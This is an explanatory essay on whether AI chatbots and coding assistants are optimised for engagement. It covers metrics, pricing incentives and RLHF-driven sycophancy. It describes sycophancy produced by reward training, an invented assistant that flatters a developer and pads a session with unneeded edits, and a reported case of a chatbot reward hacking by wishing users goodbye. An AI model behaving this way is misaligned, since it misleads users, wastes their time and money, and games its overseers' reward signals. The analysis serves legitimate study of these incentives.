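# Do AI products optimise for engagement instead of the user's goals? The case of coding assistants

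## What does it mean to optimise an AI product for engagement?

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by time, sessions, return visits and, for a chatbot, turns (one message from the user plus the reply). A company optimises a product for engagement when it chooses to ship the version that raises those numbers. The practice is older than AI. *How to choose the right UX metrics for your product*, a GV guide by a Google researcher, gives YouTube as an example of a product for which engagement was one of the most important goals, and suggests measuring it by minutes watched per user per day. That measure at least makes sense for a video site, since people go there to watch videos.

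People usually use AI products to get something done. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions and draft text. Coding assistants help write software, and range from autocomplete to coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Both run on language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Critics argue that a company whose revenue depends on repeated use will design its product to keep people using it, even when that does not help them finish or understand their work. The companies mostly reply that people come back to what works. For example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Our goals are aligned with yours."

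### Four targets

Engagement is the easiest target to measure, because the product's own logs contain it. Turns and minutes are there as soon as a session ends. Retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, takes as long as the period in question. GitHub, whose coding assistant is called Copilot, gives its business customers figures such as chat requests per active user, and has a day's data ready within two full days. (Cognitive engagement, the mental effort a person puts into a task, is something else. A developer can prompt an assistant forty times in an afternoon and think hard about none of the replies.)

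Approval is whether the user liked a response at the time. Users can show it within seconds by giving a thumbs-up, choosing between two answers or accepting a code suggestion. Companies also infer it from what users do next. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how the coding assistant Cursor uses a language model to read the user's next message. It treats moving on to another feature as a sign of satisfaction and pasting in an error report as a sign of dissatisfaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) trains a model to predict users' satisfaction from their feedback, on the grounds that most benchmarks assume the agent works alone.

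People may not benefit most from the AI answers they like best. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested several styles of AI advice on people who were judging the accuracy of information. Their favourite style produced no significant gain in accuracy, and the style that produced the largest gain ranked third in their preferences.

Task success means that the person got what they came for, and for software, the evidence arrives at different times. Automated tests run in seconds or minutes. Review by a colleague takes hours. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that changes proposed by the coding agent Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, the longest wait among five agents. Finding out whether the code lasts takes months, and the result can depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab,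 2026) followed 854,139 lines of human and agent code for at least five months after developers had accepted them into projects. For one agent, Devin, it compared agent and human code across projects in 22 ways. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of these comparisons when each line counted as an independent observation, but in only three once the calculation allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

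User understanding is a person's ability to explain, check and change the result without the tool. Logs don't record this, so someone has to test the user without the assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, testing developers on concepts, code reading and debugging after a programming task. Checking whether the understanding lasts requires another test at least a week later.

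The data that is quick and easy to collect mostly measures engagement and approval. A team deciding whether to ship an update will have plenty of this data and some test results, but almost no evidence of whether the code will stay in the codebase or whether anyone understood it.

### A failing login test

An invented example shows how far the targets can diverge. A developer maintains a small online shop. An automated test logs in a made-up customer, waits a minute, and fails because the customer has been logged out. The cause is a single line of code that compares two times in different time zones. The developer opens a coding assistant and pastes in the error. Here are three ways the session could go.

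In the quick session, the assistant finds the line, corrects it and gives the reason in a sentence. The test passes and she closes the window after two turns.

The chatty session takes nine turns over half an hour. The assistant calls the user's question excellent, tries a longer login period and then a different clock setting, praises her patience, and ends each reply by offering another improvement. She enjoys the session and the test eventually passes, but the assistant has edited four files, and most of the edits are unnecessary.

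In the teaching session, the assistant asks her to print the two times side by side and say what she notices. She is a little irritated, because she could have had the answer by now, but she spots the gap and writes the correction herself.

| Target and measure | Quick session | Chatty session | Teaching session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: turns and minutes | 2 turns, 4 minutes (lowest) | 9 turns, 35 minutes (highest) | 5 turns, 25 minutes (middle) |
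| Approval: her rating out of 5 on the spot | 4 (middle) | 5 (highest) | 3 (lowest) |
| Task success: lasting fix, and time taken | Fix intact after three months, fastest (highest) | A colleague has had to undo half the edits (lowest) | Fix intact after three months, slower (middle) |
| User understanding: explaining the bug a week later, unaided | Remembers the line but not the reason (middle) | Cannot explain it (lowest) | Explains it and finds the same mistake elsewhere (highest) |

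A company that chose between these sessions by number of turns or by ratings would choose the chatty one. If it measured whether fixes lasted, it would choose the quick session, and if it tested users' understanding, it would choose the teaching session. If it only checked whether the login test passed, it could not tell the three apart.

Which session is best for her depends on the user's goal, meaning what she wanted from the session and would still endorse later. If a release is due at noon, she wants the quick one. If she will be maintaining the login code for years, the teaching session may be worth the irritation. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, similarly treats reliance on the model as acceptable where the person would endorse it on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write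 it. An assistant can therefore help her without teaching her. It's much harder to think of a goal that the chatty session serves best, unless she mainly wanted company.

Retention also doesn't show whether a session served the user's goals. She might come back after the quick session because it worked, or after the chatty one because it was pleasant. She might return after either because the same bug has turned up in another file and she doesn't recognise it.

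### Where a company can shape the product

The deepest changes happen in post-training, when a language model that has already learned from text is tuned to behave a certain way with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. Their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

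The weights given to different signals can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that correctness and predicted liking each run from 0 to 1. A plain reply that fixes the login bug gets 1 for correctness and 0.5 for liking. A flattering reply that misses the bug gets 0 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and liking 0.2, the plain reply wins by 0.90 to 0.18. If the weights are swapped, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.60. Training would then push the model towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

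Companies can also change the instructions and software around the model. The instructions, or system prompt, are standing text that the model receives before the user's message. The software, called a harness, controls which files and tools the model can use. These changes take hours, while retraining takes far longer, and they can have surprising effects. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less wordy by adding a line to its system prompt that asked for final replies of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. This was roughly the opposite of padding out a session, but it still made the product worse at coding. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one later evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line after four days.

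Interface features are a third place to intervene. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. Anthropic has built a dashboard that shows people when they use Claude and what for, so they can judge whether the time fits their goals. Defaults matter too, because people rarely change them. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, most users stayed on the lower setting even after the company added notices about it. A designer could also build in the teaching session. Lau (2025), who surveyed 90 coding assistants with Philip Guo, found that the 58 industry products focused on speed and smooth integration, while some of the 32 academic prototypes slowed users down to encourage reflection.

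Pricing is the last of the four. Flat subscriptions, usage-based charges, usage limits and advertising each change how much one more turn is worth to the company.

### Proxies, A/B tests and a bug at Bing

When a company builds a new version of its product, it needs to know whether the new version is better. It can rarely measure this directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. It then often runs an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the proxy between the groups. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the proxy may still be a poor measure of whether the product is better.

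The best-known illustration comes from web search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. Two of the company's main measures nevertheless improved, with queries per user rising by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these now looked more useful by comparison.

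The researchers' remedy was to take the query count apart:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of the experiment fixes the number of users. Sessions per user should rise, they argued, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should fall, but only if people are still completing their tasks, since a fall can also mean that they have given up. A good product therefore raises one part of "more use" and should usually lower another. Turns in a coding session are much like queries in a search session, in that nine of them may reflect a hard problem or a poor assistant.

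Coding products have proxies that are more closely tied to the work. Heule and Katz say that Cursor's A/B tests track the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals, which they call the Keep Rate. The chatty session would score low on this measure of edit persistence. Code may also remain because nobody dares to change it, so a high Keep Rate can still mislead.

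### When engagement is a good sign

Engagement often rises when a product helps users reach their goals. Developers keep using an assistant that fixes their bugs and stop using one that doesn't. This is the reasoning behind Bing's sessions-per-user metric, and OpenAI gives the same reason for tracking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The link is weaker when people have little choice about using the product. GV's guide warns that engagement may mean little for a tool that employees have to use every day, as many do with coding assistants.

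OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that higher engagement does not always mean a product is helping its users more. OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Anthropic, arguing against advertisements in Claude, wrote that time spent and return visits are not necessarily aligned with being helpful, and that the most useful interaction might be a short one. The dispute is therefore about how common cases like the chatty session and the Bing bug are in AI products, and what companies do when a change raises engagement without helping the user.

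### Three claims that people run together

"AI products are optimised for engagement" can mean that companies have an incentive to prolong use, that they train or design their products to prolong it, or that users are worse off as a result. Each can be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

The evidence for an incentive to optimise for engagement is commercial, and includes prices, contracts, the cost of serving one more turn, and the figures that managers and investors reward. Anthropic provided some when it wrote that advertisements would introduce such an incentive. Evidence of an incentive does not establish what any company has done.

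Evidence that training or design acts on the incentive would include the reward signals and their weights, or records showing that a company chose what to ship because it raised use in A/B tests. Outsiders seldom see these, so they study the product's behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a language model a checklist of engagement hooks to look for in an assistant's replies, including withheld information, loose ends that create a reason to return, and guilt about the user's absence. A high count would show that the hooks are present but not why, because a model can pick up such phrases from ordinary human writing as well as from rewards for approval. Company denials also need careful reading. In January 2026 OpenAI wrote that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which leaves open how much weight it gives to return visits.

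Testing the claim of harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, on outcomes users would endorse, such as finished work or what they can do later without help. Randomised trials of AI assistance have measured such outcomes, with mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's trial, where developers with AI did worse on a later quiz, and one by Contractor and Reyes, where access to an assistant raised unaided test scores. Both compared people who had AI with people who did not, so even a clear loss would not show that optimising for engagement had caused it. A trial could test this by giving one group of developers an assistant tuned to bring them back and another group the same model tuned for fixes that last, then comparing what each group finished and could explain.

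## Does selling repeated use reward a company for prolonging it?

People who say that AI companies have an incentive to prolong use often argue only that the companies earn money when people come back. They would need several more steps to show that this leads to a product that wastes people's time.

1. The company earns more when people use the product more.
2. The extra use brings in more money than it costs to serve.
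3. The company can increase use in ways that do nothing for the user's goal.
4. Users, or whoever pays for them, neither leave nor cut back when this happens.
5. So the company makes more money by prolonging use than by quickly getting users what they came for.

Selling repeated use doesn't always reward a company for prolonging it. Showing someone another video costs a website almost nothing, but every turn with a language model uses expensive computing, so extra use can lose money. People with a bug to fix may also be quicker to leave than people passing the time.

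### How more use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how use of a media platform can grow while its value to the user shrinks. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would put the bowl out of reach.

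The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. She consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. Four quantities determine how the visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
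- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

At first she gets something out of each item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

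expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, her reflective side anticipates this and she doesn't visit. The table applies the formulas to invented content, with W set to 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Items per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
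| Padded | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that recorded only session length couldn't distinguish the second row from the third. In both, her visits double in length to four items, but one doubles the value she gets and the other halves it. The last row has the longest visits, and she gets no value from them. If the platform made the content any more moreish, she would quit, so its data would show engagement rising steadily and then dropping to zero.

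Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best content available, it either is more moreish (higher p) or holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item (higher q and lower v). If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, a platform that maximises engagement also serves its users nearly as well as it can.

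Of the two, longer interest with less value per item is easier to picture in a coding assistant. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. The developer in the chatty login session was in a similar position. She could stay for nine turns without being weak-willed, because she still wanted the bug fixed.

The formulas fit coding poorly. They give each item an independent value, whereas a debugging session delivers most of its value at the end, and one turn can undo the work of another. But a company that looks only at its logs has the same problem in both cases. The remedies that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest would also work for an assistant. A company can survey people after sessions, and it can check whether fewer people choose to start a session when sessions are longer. It can also suggest a break and see how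 many people leave. If many do, they were probably staying on impulse. OpenAI's break reminders in ChatGPT could provide this kind of evidence.

### Advertising

Whether a company gains from the extra use depends on how it charges. Advertising has the worst reputation, because each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI now earns money this way from ChatGPT's free tier. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), defends advertising in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by arguing that people often come to ChatGPT when they are about to make a decision, and that relevant, clearly labelled options are useful to them then. If so, an advertiser should pay more for one question about which laptop to buy than for an hour of small talk. But Friar also writes that as AI moves from novelty to habit, use becomes "deeper and more persistent", and that this strengthens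 the economics of the platform. OpenAI denies optimising for time spent, but it benefits financially from habitual use.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued for keeping Claude free of advertising, partly because advertising could distort its advice. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers can explore the likely causes, while one with advertisers has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argued that the incentive to maximise engagement would remain even if a company kept advertisements separate from the answers, and that advertising tends to spread once a product has it. The Bing bug supports the concern about separate advertisements, because Bing's advertisements were outside the search results and still earned more when the results got worse.

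Anthropic had a commercial interest in drawing this contrast with OpenAI, and its argument doesn't settle whether its own income from subscriptions and model use creates a similar incentive. Advertising may be a poor fit for coding agents, because an extra turn is profitable only if its advertisements earn more than the turn costs to serve, and an agent may read dozens of files in one turn. Among the main coding tools, Cursor comes closest to having a link to advertising. SpaceX, which bought the company in August 2026, sells Cursor as part of a subscription to the social network X, and Cursor's *Pricing* lists fewer advertisements in the X timeline among the subscription's benefits.

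### A hundred bugs, fixed in two turns or six

Most serious users of coding assistants pay for them, or their employers do. A flat subscription costs the same each month however much they use it. Per-token pricing charges for the amount of text processed, measured in tokens, which are units of text often shorter than a word. Wasted turns therefore add to the bill under per-token pricing but not under a flat subscription.

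Suppose a developer fixes 100 bugs a month and each turn costs the company 4 cents to serve. She can pay a flat $20 a month or a token price that works out to 10 cents a turn. If each bug takes two turns, she uses 200 turns, which cost the company $8 to serve. The company collects $20 on either plan, for a profit of $12. Now suppose the assistant needs three or six turns to fix each bug. The last column adds a plan that has become common, a flat fee with an allowance (here 300 turns) and a charge of 10 cents for each turn beyond it.

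| Turns per bug | Cost of serving her | Profit, per token | Profit, flat | Profit, flat with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| 3 | $12 | $18 | $8 | $8 |
| 6 | $24 | $36 | −$4 | $26 |

On the per-token plan, the company triples its profit if the assistant takes six turns per bug instead of two. On the flat plan, every extra turn costs the company money, so prolonging sessions pays only if it makes her more likely to renew. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, they stay for ten months on average and bring in $120 of profit each at two turns per bug. At three turns, the profit falls to $8 a month, so they would have to stay for more than 15 months to be worth more, which requires a renewal rate above 93%. That is possible if people enjoy the chattier assistant. At six turns, the company loses money on her every month, so no renewal rate is high enough.

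The need for renewals also limits padding on the per-token plan, because a developer who pays $60 for what used to cost $20 may go elsewhere. With the same ten-month starting point, six turns are more profitable than two only if the renewal rate stays above 70%.

These numbers probably understate the difference between the plans, because later turns tend to cost more than earlier ones. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) explains that before each new action, an agent re-reads the original prompt and everything that followed it, so most of the cost comes from input text. If every turn adds the same amount of text, an agent reads three units in total over two turns (1 + 2) and 21 over six. That is seven times as much reading for three times as many turns, though vendors charge less for text the model has read recently.

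Flat pricing has cost vendors enough that some have changed how they charge. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes*, GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, said that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same amount, and that GitHub had absorbed much of the difference. According to LeadDev, internal documents suggested that the cost of serving Copilot's customers nearly doubled between January and April 2026. Cursor had the same problem a year earlier. It stopped counting requests in June 2025 because the hardest ones cost about ten times as much as simple ones, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Cursor*. Even so, Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates that the company had a gross margin of about minus 20%, meaning it spent roughly $1.20 serving its customers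 for each dollar they paid.

So under flat pricing the incentive argument often fails at its second step, because extra use costs more than it brings in. GitHub (2026) responded by announcing that from June every Copilot plan would include a monthly allotment of credits, used up according to the tokens a customer consumes. This change removed a loss on long sessions and made them a source of revenue when customers buy more credits.

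### Token prices and wordy code

Fred Benenson criticised token pricing in *The Perverse Incentives of Vibe Coding* (2025). Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it. Assistants often produce far more code than a task needs. Because vendors charge by the token, he argued, they earn more from long-winded code than from a short, elegant solution, so they have little financial reason to make their models concise. The model must also read the wordy code next time, so the customer can end up paying for it repeatedly.

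Economic theory predicts an incentive in the same direction. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that payment per token can reward wordiness, but that subscriptions can reward settling for lower quality to save on computing. A flat-rate vendor's assistant might stop after a quick, shallow attempt at the login bug and leave the developer to discover that the fix didn't work.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, work out when each fault is worse. In their model, a supplier chooses between a small and a large amount of hidden computation, such as internal reasoning and draft answers that the user pays for but never sees. Under metered pricing the supplier may choose the large amount because it raises the bill, and under a fixed price it may choose the small amount because that saves money. The larger amount is worth having only if a correct answer is worth more to the user than

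(extra losses from errors + extra cost of waiting + extra computing cost) / (increase in the chance of a correct answer)

Suppose the extra computation costs 10 cents, the wait costs the developer another 5 cents, errors stay the same, and the chance of a correct answer rises by 5 percentage points. The extra computation is then worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than $0.15/0.05, or $3. A correct fix is worth far more than that to a developer with a release due at noon, so a flat-rate vendor that economised on computation would serve her badly. If she is writing a throwaway script and a correct answer is worth less than $3, a vendor with metered pricing would give her more computation than she needs.

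Feng and Stiller also tested five model set-ups on 106 programming problems, and had price lists for three of them. In every configuration they measured for those three, the metered bill grew faster than the cost of running the model as computation increased. This is some of the best evidence that extra tokens are profitable to sell. But they studied repeated attempts at a single answer with the trained model held fixed, so the result doesn't show that anyone trained a model to be wordy.

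Friar writes that when developers and businesses buy direct access to OpenAI's models, their spending grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". But OpenAI charges for that access by the token, so spending tracks outcomes only as long as each outcome takes the same number of tokens. Benenson's complaint that an outcome can take more tokens than it should therefore casts doubt on Friar's claim.

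Sometimes one company controls the number of turns and another sells the tokens. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, individuals who use another company's model, such as Claude, pay that company's list price. Cursor therefore gains nothing from an extra turn unless it gets a discount. Teams pay another 25 cents per million tokens on many of these models, which gives Cursor a small stake in longer sessions. Its stake is larger when customers use Cursor's own models beyond their allowance.

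### What the four main tools charge

By late 2026 all four of the main coding tools sold some version of the plan in the table's last column. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Pro, the cheapest plan with Claude Code, at $20 a month, and Anthropic sells the larger Max plan for $100. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, comes with ChatGPT plans. *Codex Pricing* lists Plus at $20, and Morph still gave that price in the autumn. *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more expensive plans. The Copilot prices below come from SAMexpert's *GitHub Copilot Licensing Guide* (2026). The Cursor prices are from November, shortly before SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

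| Tool | Price per month | What the price includes | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Pro $20, Max $100 | Five-hour and weekly limits, five times higher on Max | Usage credits |
| Codex | Plus $20, Pro $100, $200 or $500 | Five-hour and weekly limits on Plus; an allowance but no five-hour limit on Pro | Credits |
| GitHub Copilot | Pro $10, Pro+ $39, Max $100, Business $19 per user | Monthly credits, used up by tokens | More credits |
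| Grok Build (formerly Cursor) | Plus $8, Premium $30, Super $100, Ultra $200 | A weekly pool for its own models | Prepaid credit, from Premium up for other companies' models |

The allowances can be tight. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in a five-hour window. Unused GitHub credits expire at the end of each month, which gives subscribers a small reason to find uses for them.

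Plan prices also track usage allowances fairly closely. Claude's Max plan costs five times as much as Pro and has five times the allowance. Cursor gives a volume discount, with its Ultra plan offering 50 times the usage of Plus for 25 times the price. A developer whose assistant wastes turns will outgrow a cheaper plan sooner, and the vendor can then sell her a more expensive one.

### Limits and rivals

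Even so, Anthropic doesn't seem to be trying to keep its heaviest users in the product. When it announced weekly limits on Claude Code in July 2025, it complained of subscribers who ran the tool around the clock. Its plans now have both a five-hour and a weekly limit, although Anthropic waives the five-hour one for verified customers on its top plan, Ultra. The weekly limit can lock heavy users out for days, which a company wouldn't do if it wanted as much engagement as possible at a fixed price.

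Events in 2026 suggest a narrower explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve them. In May it gained the use of a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 processors and, as ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reported, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits. It also raised the weekly limits by 50% from 13 May to 19 August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Anthropic was apparently happy for people to use Claude Code more once it had the capacity.

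The limits only partly address Benenson's argument, because all four vendors let customers pay to continue. In the invented example, if the assistant takes three turns per bug instead of two, the developer stays within her allowance and the extra turns cost the company money. If it takes six, the allowance runs out by mid-month and she buys $30 worth of extra turns. If she waits for the reset instead, the company saves on computing and she gets half as many bugs fixed. The company's incentive to waste turns is therefore weakest with light users and strongest with heavy users who are willing to pay.

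Competition is a more general check. Vendors use efficiency as a selling point. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Elon Musk advertised a new model, Grok 4.5, as "more token-efficient and lower cost" than a rival class of models. Its maker, then called SpaceXAI, claimed it had twice the token efficiency and needed half as many steps per task, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. This is evidence against the idea that vendors always gain from longer sessions. Competition may also have loosened Anthropic's limits. The company had planned to remove Claude Fable 5 from its subscriptions, then kept it in the more expensive plans with a reduced allowance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, this was probably because OpenAI had released a similar model at a third of the cost.

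Switching between tools is also easy. The Japanese outlet ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) describes commands in Grok Build that import a developer's Claude Code settings and resume sessions started in Claude Code or Codex. Grok Build also offers models from several companies, but rivals can withdraw theirs. OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November, and Engadget reports that the company has extended it only temporarily.

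A developer can't easily notice that she should switch, because she never sees the two-turn session she might have had instead of the six-turn one. Large bills make waste easier to spot, and someone who wastes $15 a month has much less reason to look for it. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike describes how his team found that its agents cost as much as a good engineer, then cut the spending sharply within a couple of days while keeping most of its speed. He hears of more teams doing the same every week. Buyers do respond, but Pike's team had paid for a good deal of work it didn't need before anyone looked closely.

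### When the buyer wants more use

In many companies, the employer pays for employees' coding assistants, traditionally by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each employee with access. The vendor earns nothing directly from an extra turn under this arrangement, but it needs the employer to renew, and the employer may judge the tool by a dashboard showing how many people use it and how often. This gives the vendor a reason to keep every employee using the tool, though not necessarily to prolong each session. Seat-only pricing is becoming less common for coding tools. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing, cites Copilot as a product sold by the seat that added usage charges in mid-2025.

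Some employers go further and reward use itself. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, calls the resulting behaviour "tokenmaxxing". A Salesforce engineer told the newsletter about a desktop widget that shows employees their AI spending, updated every 15 minutes, alongside the minimum the company expects. In one week the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Employees can also look up any colleague's spending on a separate web page. At another company, a recently hired engineer was using far more tokens than the work required, for fear that managers would otherwise consider them insufficiently "AI-native". These accounts come from individual engineers and don't show how common such targets are.

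When managers expect developers to spend a minimum amount on an assistant, they remove the main check on padding, which is that buyers object to wasted turns. In the invented example, a developer on the per-token plan spends $20 a month if her assistant fixes bugs in two turns and $60 if it takes six. If her manager expects at least $50, she looks like a better employee when she uses the assistant that takes six turns. The vendor doesn't have to do anything to cause this, and would lose revenue by correcting it.

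An employer may still have a sensible reason to set a target temporarily, because people often need practice before a new tool helps them, and some won't try it unprompted. The target becomes a problem when it outlasts the trial period, or when managers use it to compare staff who have already learned the tool.

In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding independently verified tasks per unit of cost instead. An agent rewarded this way has a reason to stop when further computation would probably not be worth its cost. They simulated single interactions, changes in behaviour over time, and collaboration within organisations, and found that the new reward made AI-assisted work more efficient with little loss in verified performance. They also designed a payment scheme under which employees, the firm and the AI provider all gain from the switch. The simulations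 did not test how real employees would behave when worried about a performance review.

Vendors could also charge for results, so that a bug fixed in six turns would cost the customer no more than one fixed in two. Several are promoting this pricing, according to *Teaming Up with AI*, but someone has to check that the result is good, and such checks are costly and often unreliable. If a few vendors come to dominate the market, only large customers may be able to negotiate pricing based on results. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also points out that agents can't predict how many tokens a task will take, which makes it hard for vendors to quote a price for a fix in advance.

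## How can training on user feedback produce engagement-seeking behaviour?

A company can unintentionally train a chatbot to seek users' approval or prolong conversations. If users react slightly better to flattery than to plain answers, training on those reactions will make the model flatter them more.

### From a reaction to a changed model

Paid raters compare two of the model's replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, while users tap a thumbs-up or keep talking. Most replies in a live product get no explicit reaction, so the company trains a separate reward model to predict how people would have reacted. Those predictions are then used to score the model's replies during reinforcement learning. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After releasing the new version, the company can collect reactions to it and repeat the process.

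Reward models that learn from paired choices usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the chance that people prefer y to another reply z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins 55% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the training step as a search for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

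E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the new model gives reply y to prompt x, and π_base(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, or average score, of the new model's replies. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's and is zero if they haven't changed. The number β sets the weight training gives to reward. A larger β weakens the penalty for drift, so the new model can move further from the starting model.

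The best solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

### Five points of approval

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model can answer the developer with the failing login test in two ways. Both answers contain the correct one-line fix, but one also calls her question excellent and her code unusually clean. When people see the two side by side, 55% prefer the flattering one, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2. The starting model flatters in 20% of its replies.

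| Strength of optimisation, β | Replies that flatter | Replies with the correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 23% | 100% |
| 3 | 31% | 100% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% |
| 20 | 93% | 100% |

Nearly half the raters preferred the plain reply, yet strong optimisation almost eliminates it. Training moves towards whichever reply wins on average, even narrowly, instead of producing each reply in proportion to how many people prefer it. The drift penalty slows this down, but any β above zero still increases the flattery.

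Both replies in the example fix the bug, so the developer gets working code either way. If the flattering reply had failed to fix it, which one scored higher would have depended on the weight given to correctness. Correctness affects the score only if raters notice the mistake or if passing tests earns a separate reward.

Training on user feedback can produce a flattering assistant even if nobody wants one. Raters pick the replies they like, one team builds a reward model that accurately predicts their choices, and another team trains the assistant to score higher on it. This training makes high-scoring phrases more probable, so the assistant can flatter users without aiming to keep them around. Flattery in a shipped product therefore isn't good evidence that the company chose it. It becomes fair to ask about the company's intentions once it has seen the behaviour in its own tests and is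 deciding whether to release the model anyway.

### Approval training can shorten a conversation

Training a model on approval, retention and conversation length can push it in opposite directions, though critics often treat them as one target. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which people do for about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and a weight of 0 (baseline), 0.1 (moderate) or 0.3 (aggressive) on predicted hearts. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%.

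The models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so farewells predict hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which sometimes responded to gibberish by repeatedly wishing people a lovely day. This is reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well in a way its designers didn't want. Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so training on approval had made the chatbot less likely to invite another turn.

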